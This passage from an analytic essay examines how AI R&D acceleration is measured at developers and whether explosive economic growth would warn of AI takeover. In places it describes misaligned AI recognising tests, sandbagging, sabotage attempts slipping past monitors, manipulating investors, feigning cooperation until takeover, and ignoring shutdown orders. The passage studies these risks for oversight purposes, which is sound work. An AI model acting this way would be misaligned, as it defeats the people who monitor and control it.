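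Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, because they record automation that has already happened. But these metrics lag behind changes in the laboratory, and economic output would respond even later. A more serious problem is that progress may not rise in proportion to automation. By Amdahl's law, going from 95% to 99% automation could raise the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold, yet would look like a small change in the data.

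Toner and colleagues also want better access to such indicators, which in early 2026 depended on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. But they doubt that more data would settle the dispute between those who expect rapid automation and those who expect an early plateau, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI came to write all of a company's code, one group could see the start of an explosion in AI progress, while the other could conclude that AI had automated only the easy part of the research.

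### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

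The main published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. According to Lorica, adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later change look bigger than it was.

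Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, so it is narrower than AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. AI may be improving more slowly at the open-ended work that running a laboratory, or seizing power, would require.

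METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI's help with research, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but the result doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling. Suppose people's work takes up 55% of a research project's time, and the rest is waiting for training runs. If the people become 12 times faster and the waiting doesn't change, the project takes about half as long.

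Outsiders would have had trouble finding the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and no lasting change in pace. A single jump no longer explains the scores once unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz says METR's own team also had not expected a substantial acceleration.

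Readers can't check most of the case, so they have to trust METR's judgment. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that the confidential details could help other developers speed up their own work. That concern is reasonable, since faster AI research could bring the danger closer.

The assessment was also slow. The acceleration apparently began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. Much of that delay was avoidable, because Anthropic had many of the scores as soon as it tested each model.

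### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) compared the running time of the company's AI agents with the working time of its research staff. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power by then.

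Agents can run for a long time and achieve nothing, so their success rate is more informative than their running time. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

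Doubling the success rate on single tasks can more than double the success rate on projects made up of several tasks. If a project consists of three such tasks in a row, and success on each is independent, agents would have finished about 1% of projects unaided in March and 10% in October.

But the average can also rise when agents haven't improved at any task. Suppose 30% of the tasks are monitoring and 70% are inference code. At the October success rates, agents complete 41% of all tasks. If researchers notice what agents are good at and raise monitoring to 60% of the mix, agents complete 57%. OpenAI's September data showed that the mix was changing and that monitoring was among the uses that grew notably.

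The September post also shows how much people still contributed. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents do worse when results are hard to check, the published success rates are too high.

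### Tests of capability and task length

Developers and outside groups also test AI on fixed sets of tasks, which makes models easier to compare. Some tests cover skills needed for AI research, such as fixing software or reproducing a published paper's results. Chan and colleagues regard these tests as leading indicators, since a company can't hand work over to a model until the model is able to do it.

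METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long human experts take to do each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on coding tasks that take experts 70 minutes.

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on which models are included in the trend. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or just over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the trend among models from 2024 and 2025 suggests a doubling about every 3.5 months, or more than tenfold a year. Starting from 70 minutes, nine months of growth would bring the horizon to just under three hours at the slower rate and about seven hours at the faster one.

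Other measures accelerated around the same time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were becoming more common. But most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

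Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. Such tests can quickly become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached the top of all the company's cyber tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model. METR wrote in the title of one post that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure."

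Developers can also test their safeguards by instructing a model to sabotage research in a realistic but isolated environment and counting how often their monitors catch the attempt. If monitors catch 95 of 100 attempts, an AI that tries once will probably fail, but one that makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one past them. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being instructed to.

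### Thresholds and safeguards

A measurement is more useful as a warning if people have decided beforehand what to do about it. The large developers have safety frameworks that describe dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level calls for. Chan and colleagues compare how three of them treat automated research:

| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
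| OpenAI ("High" level) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | AI could significantly accelerate AI development, which calls for high security |

A threshold can work quickly, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI then required researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing used to train Astra-class models fell by 59%. No economic aggregate could have prompted a response that fast. However, researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline, so the restriction barely reduced total computing in the training work that OpenAI analyzed.

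Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to apply. Brinsa reports that in August 2026 the company publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed. A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

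On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on expectations is sensible for an early warning, because a company that waits for proof has less time to respond. But if the July models had already crossed the threshold, the public learned of it almost four months later. The BEA usually publishes its first estimate of GDP for July through September at the end of October, before the date of Anthropic's filing.

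The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to progress between 2018 and 2024. If Anthropic's progress also sped up by 90% in 2024, as progress in the best models did on Epoch AI's index, a further doubling would make it almost four times as fast as just before that acceleration. Anthropic would then have passed a factor of two well before anyone announced it, though much of the earlier speed-up probably came from new training methods rather than from AI doing research.

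An automatic rule would still require judgment. If a law required a developer to pause once its progress had doubled in speed, the pause would depend on a technical choice about the difficulty of test questions, since METR's calculations of the speedup ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that choice. A developer that wanted to continue could defend the choice that gave the lower number.

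### How direct measures can fail

Test scores may be a poor guide to performance on real work. Research involves vague goals and long projects with messy feedback, while most tests consist of clear tasks with graded answers. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced software developers working on their own projects took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools than without them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason not to assume that a model that does well on coding tests speeds up the people who use it.

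The developers in the trial believed that AI was making them faster, which is also a reason to distrust surveys. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or trade it for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

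Surveys can also err by understating risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that the danger from automated research was very low. It found that the staff survey behind the argument was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

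For takeover risk, the most worrying weakness of tests is that models increasingly recognize them and change their behavior. Suppose a test catches 90% of misaligned models that don't recognize it and none of those that do. It would catch 72% of misaligned models if a fifth of them recognized it, but only 9% if nine-tenths did. Test results could therefore improve as models become more capable and more dangerous. A misaligned model might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. Records of real research are harder to fake this way, because a model that hides its ability there is less useful to the company and gets less influence.

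Too many warnings can also be a problem. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on each new model, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 33% chance of at least one false alarm per model. With ten models a year, the developer would have to investigate about three harmless models annually, and people might stop taking alarms seriously. If the developer acted only when at least two tests raised an alarm, false alarms would fall to about one every 20 months, but the developer would miss any danger that only one test could detect.

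Companies may also exaggerate automation to attract customers and investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. Outside evaluators can correct some of this, but companies decide which evaluators to give access to and, as at Anthropic, what those evaluators can publish.

### Comparison with the economic aggregates

| Measure | When it can first change | Main reason to doubt it | Who can see it |
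|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and productivity growth | After businesses adopt AI widely | Noise and revisions hide small changes | Everyone |
| Labor share | After firms automate jobs | Prices and the mix of industries also affect it | Everyone |
| Tests of released models | On release, or shortly before | Tests may not resemble real work | Mostly everyone |
| Tests of unreleased models | During training | Models may recognize the tests | The developer and invited evaluators |
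| Speed of progress at a developer | Within a few new models | Estimates depend on technical choices | The developer; outsiders see conclusions |
| Research tasks that agents complete | When researchers start using a model | The mix of tasks changes | The developer; outsiders see occasional reports |
| Subversion incidents | At the first attempt that someone detects | AI may hide its attempts | The developer |

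The public can't see most of the measures with the longest lead time, but this is because of policy rather than technical limits. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, starting with subversion incidents, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and how companies divide their computing and research spending. Officials could then learn of an acceleration without the details reaching competitors. OpenAI has gone further, saying that the law should require companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself.

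Chan and colleagues consider industry-wide aggregates as one form of confidential reporting. Aggregates would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide rapid progress at a single company, which is also a weakness of world output as a warning sign. If one of five equally large developers doubled its speed of progress and the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20%, and officials might put that down to noise while the leading company pulled away from the rest.

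## What an explosive-growth milestone says about takeover risk

Economic growth can mislead as a warning sign of dangerous AI in two ways. It may fail to accelerate when AI is dangerous, or it may accelerate when AI is not. Interpreting growth figures requires knowing how often each error would occur, and nobody knows either rate. The dispute over whether output accelerates before a takeover is about how often the first error would occur.

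### Growth as a diagnostic test

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI capable of a takeover already exists, and expects fast growth in 5% of the cases in which it doesn't. Let *h* be the share of dangerous cases in which fast growth comes first. If growth is ordinary, Bayes' rule gives

chance of danger = 0.1 × (1 − *h*) / (0.1 × (1 − *h*) + 0.9 × 0.95).

The inputs are invented, but they show how much depends on *h*:

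| Share of dangerous cases in which fast growth comes first | Chance of danger if growth is ordinary | Chance of danger if growth is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 55% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 are dangerous. If fast growth comes first in 20% of the dangerous cases, the other 80 look ordinary. So do 855 harmless cases, which means that 80 of the 935 ordinary-looking cases, or 8.6%, are dangerous. If fast growth comes first in 90% of the dangerous cases, only ten of them look ordinary.

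Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky would probably choose a low value of *h*, while Christiano's 2018 argument implies a high one. So anyone who cites ordinary growth to reassure Kokotajlo assumes the order of events that he disputes. The 55% row describes someone who considers 20% and 90% equally likely. For that person, seeing ordinary growth halves the estimated risk, to 5%.

Fast growth looks alarming in most of the table only because the example assumes it is rare in harmless cases. On Christiano's view, it could be common in such cases. If growth were fast in 30% of harmless cases and came first in only 20% of dangerous ones, seeing fast growth would lower the chance of danger from 10% to 6.9%.

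### What sustained explosive growth would show

Ten years of 30% growth would be strong evidence of automation, whereas one quarter of very fast growth could be a rebound from a recession. After those ten years, output would be almost 14 times as large. If the number of workers stayed the same, each unit would take about 7% as much human labor as before, so machines would have to be doing nearly all the work.

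That work would have to include physical production. Automating digital services alone wouldn't be enough, as in the earlier two-sector example. Growth of 30% could last only if machines also took over producing most of the other things people spend money on, such as housing, food and transport.

People would also depend heavily on AI. If it stopped working after those ten years and production returned to its starting level, output would fall by 93%. It might fall further, because many people would have lost their old skills and firms would have scrapped their old equipment. Even a government that suspected its AI was misaligned would do severe economic damage by switching it off.

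Explosive growth would therefore show that AI had many of the abilities and much of the access it would need to take control, but not whether it was aligned. A country could grow by 30% a year with AI that obeys an elected government, AI that obeys a few executives, or AI that is cooperating only until it can take over. The growth figures also would not show whether the point of no return had passed.

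### When growth comes first and reassures people

Growth could accelerate long before people lose control and still fail as a warning, because people usually welcome it. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this could happen. Trial and error makes AI very good at goals people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. It is harder to train AI to actually prevent crime or give people real control over resources. An automated police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might own ever more valuable shares while their AI advisers manipulated them.

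In this scenario, people really do get richer for a while. Informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and everyone may never agree at once that something is. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. AI also pursues the appearance of prosperity as one of its goals, so growth figures become less informative as AI gets better at raising them, just as exam results become less informative when schools teach to the test.

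The essay also considers AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. At first, the best way for them to gain influence is to be useful, so they make money for their owners and give sensible advice. They stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from many systems failing together. Such a failure might happen during a war or a serious cyberattack. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before the catastrophe. By then the economy might have been booming for years.

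In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that economists have already studied what happens when people rely on agents who know more than they do. Economists usually model these agents as perfectly rational, and the losses are still modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who isn't obviously worse off with smarter advisers. He expected losses to grow roughly in line with the economy. If people lose $10 of every $100 to their agents, growth from $100 to $1,000 leaves them with $900 instead of $90.

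This is a reasonable starting point for an economy in which people can still dismiss a bad agent or take it to court. It is less reassuring if AI also runs the courts, the police and the auditors, because people would then have to rely on AI to enforce their decisions against it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and those that keep people in charge fall behind their competitors. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

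Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose people direct all of an economy's output at first, and output then rises from 100 to 1,000. If they now direct 30% of it, they have 300, three times as much as before. If they direct only 5%, they have 50, half as much as before, despite the same tenfold growth in output.

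Wages could be misleading too. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers would be doing unusually well shortly before they lost their economic influence.

Davidson disagrees with much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People would stop earning wages, but some of them would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax it. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would all lose control if they had honest AI advisers warning them. He guesses that such a loss of control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a gradual process would leave more time to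 respond than a sudden takeover.

His objections are strong if AI is aligned. If it isn't, owning shares may give people as little real control as it gives the manipulated investors in Christiano's story. Davidson also develops a version of the argument that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, competition rewards people who use slightly misaligned AI, and they come to prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. Fewer and fewer people would want to respond, even though there would be plenty of time to do so.

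Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also organize against changes they dislike, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major upheaval before such AI exists. This makes a quiet slide into disempowerment less likely. But people who are getting richer have less reason to resist, and an upheaval could slow growth, which would make growth an even worse guide to what AI can do.

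### Growth after a takeover

A takeover could also come first and cause explosive growth afterwards, in which case the growth would come too late to serve as a warning. Permits, labor disputes and cautious customers would no longer hold back an AI that had seized control. It could put most of its output into building more power plants, chip factories and robots, whereas people typically consume most of what they produce.

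It is unclear whether that growth would count as GDP. The *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024), the international standard behind GDP, requires production to take place under the "responsibility, control and management" of an institutional unit, such as a household, company or government, that can own assets and make contracts. A United Nations draft chapter of the standard adds that one unit must be able to provide the output to another, with or without charge.

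If AI secretly controlled companies, their output would still count toward GDP because the companies would still legally exist. Statisticians might publish record growth without knowing that anything had changed. If AI instead replaced the companies and ran its own factories, a literal reading of the national accounting standard would exclude their output unless statisticians recognized the AI as an institutional unit.

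A United Nations note on biological resources explains that wild fish multiplying in international waters do not count as production until someone catches them, because nobody manages their growth. By the same reasoning, a robot economy that expanded outside human institutions might add to GDP only when people obtained something from it. Statisticians, if any remained, would also struggle to price things that no person wanted to buy.

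Korinek and McKelvey point out that national accounts were designed for an economy organized around humans. Their proposed AI GDP could make some kinds of disempowerment easier to see. Suppose the AI economy produces output worth 1,000 and sells 200 of it to people. If it later produces 10,000 and still sells them 200, the share sold to people has fallen from 20% to 2%. But that share could also fall because people had chosen to invest heavily in AI, so this measure wouldn't show who was in control either.

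### The 2026 bet on American growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a public bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each on the same outcome. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against Albanie and Cohen.

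The side betting on fast growth therefore wins $4 for every $1 it risks. It breaks even on average when its chance of winning is 20%, since 0.2 × $4 equals 0.8 × $1. If both sides expect to profit, the side betting on fast growth thinks the chance is higher than 20% and the other side thinks it is lower, so 20% need not be anyone's forecast.

Under the bet, growth counts as explosive only if GDP per person in some quarter is at least 15% higher than in any quarter a year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession would not count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 80 and was back at 100 a year later, it would have grown by 25% in that year but would not have passed its previous peak.

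The threshold of 15% growth in output per person is so demanding that even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with 15.4% GDP growth, might not meet it. If the population grew by 0.5% that year, output per person would rise by only 14.8%. The bettors would then wait for the BEA's third estimate, as they would for any result between 14.5% and 15.5%. Moll and Imas's reasons for expecting bottlenecks make it unlikely that growth will get even that close. The economics blog Marginal Revolution also sided with Moll in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

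The implied 20% is a probability of fast growth, not of dangerous AI, because the bet doesn't depend on whether people control the AI. If aligned AI made everyone rich, the fast-growth side would win. If AI took over in 2029 while the economy was growing by 2%, and growth never accelerated, Moll and Ho would technically win in 2034. So someone who expects AI to remain harmless and someone who expects a takeover before any acceleration could both sensibly take Moll's side.

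The bettors agreed to divide output by the number of human beings, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. If AI killed just over 13% of Americans and output stayed the same, GDP per person would therefore rise by 15%, and the fast-growth side would win. If AI killed everyone, GDP per person would be undefined and no one would be alive to collect on the bet.

The odds also depend on what money will be worth to the winners. The bettors adjust the stakes for consumer prices, but not for growth in people's wealth. If a dollar mattered half as much in a world with explosive growth, someone betting on that growth for personal gain would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so he may value them differently.

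### The bets on world output and energy

Matthew Barnett had made a similar bet with Ted Sanders in 2023, also at 4:1. Barnett wins if world output or world primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. The economist Bryan Caplan, who describes that bet in *Explosive Growth Bet*, then made his own with Barnett, covering only output.

| | Moll, MacAskill and others | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
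|---|---|---|---|
| What has to rise | US GDP per person | World output or energy use | World output |
| Rise above previous peak | At least 15% | More than 30% | More than 30% |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | Start of 2043 | Start of 2043 |
| Stakes | $60,000 against $240,000 | $1,000 against $4,000 | $500 against $2,000 |
| Stakes adjusted by | Consumer prices | US share prices | US share prices |

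Barnett argues that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, because developers can copy software cheaply and factories can make chips faster than parents can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones. He asks how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to collect building permits, though the bet requires a rise of only 30%. Caplan also says there will always be a limit to how persuasive any being can be. If so, AI couldn't simply talk regulators out of their rules. That would slow growth and make a takeover by persuasion harder, but it would do little to stop an AI that could break into computer systems.

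The energy condition makes the Barnett and Sanders bet less dependent on the rules of national accounting. After a takeover, robots that built power plants and data centers for their own use might add nothing to GDP, but they would use a lot of energy, so their growth could still meet the energy condition. But AI could become dangerous while using modest amounts of electricity, and energy use would be no better than GDP as a sign of whether people were in control.

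### Asking about growth and control separately

Barnett's forecasting question is whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043. It has the same limitation as the bets, because that growth could happen under human control or after people had lost it. Some growth forecasts also exclude catastrophes. According to an answer in the discussion of *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the probabilities in Davidson's 2021 work are conditional on civilization not collapsing. Readers therefore can't infer the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that growth stays ordinary.

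A better question would ask forecasters to divide their probability among all the possible orders of events. These two invented forecasters both give a 20% chance of fast growth:

| By the end of 2033 | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, no loss of control | 17% | 5% |
| Fast growth, then loss of control | 2% | 5% |
| Loss of control, then fast growth | 1% | 10% |
| Loss of control, no fast growth | 1% | 20% |
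| Neither | 79% | 60% |

Forecaster A gives a 4% chance of losing control, and Forecaster B gives 35%. They would also disagree about how reliably explosive growth would warn of it. Growth comes before the loss of control in half of the scenarios where Forecaster A expects control to be lost, but in only a seventh of Forecaster B's. Asking them only about growth would reveal neither disagreement.

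Growth is easier to define than loss of control. The question could use total output rather than output per person, so that deaths wouldn't count as growth, and measure it from the previous peak. It should also state how it will be resolved if the official series stops. Loss of control may have no clear moment in Christiano's scenario, and after a takeover there might be no honest judge to settle the question.

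Forecasters could instead predict events that people could still verify and act on. For example, they could predict whether an AI system will keep running for a week after its developer and a court have both ordered it to stop, or whether a military command will find that its automated systems are ignoring a lawful order. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Forecasters could set a threshold for either measure and predict whether AI will cross it before growth reaches 15%.

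Many of these events could happen without a takeover, because of an ordinary malfunction or because people had willingly delegated a decision. A capable misaligned AI might also avoid all of them until it was ready. But forecasters could settle bets on these events while money still mattered, unlike bets on the takeover itself.
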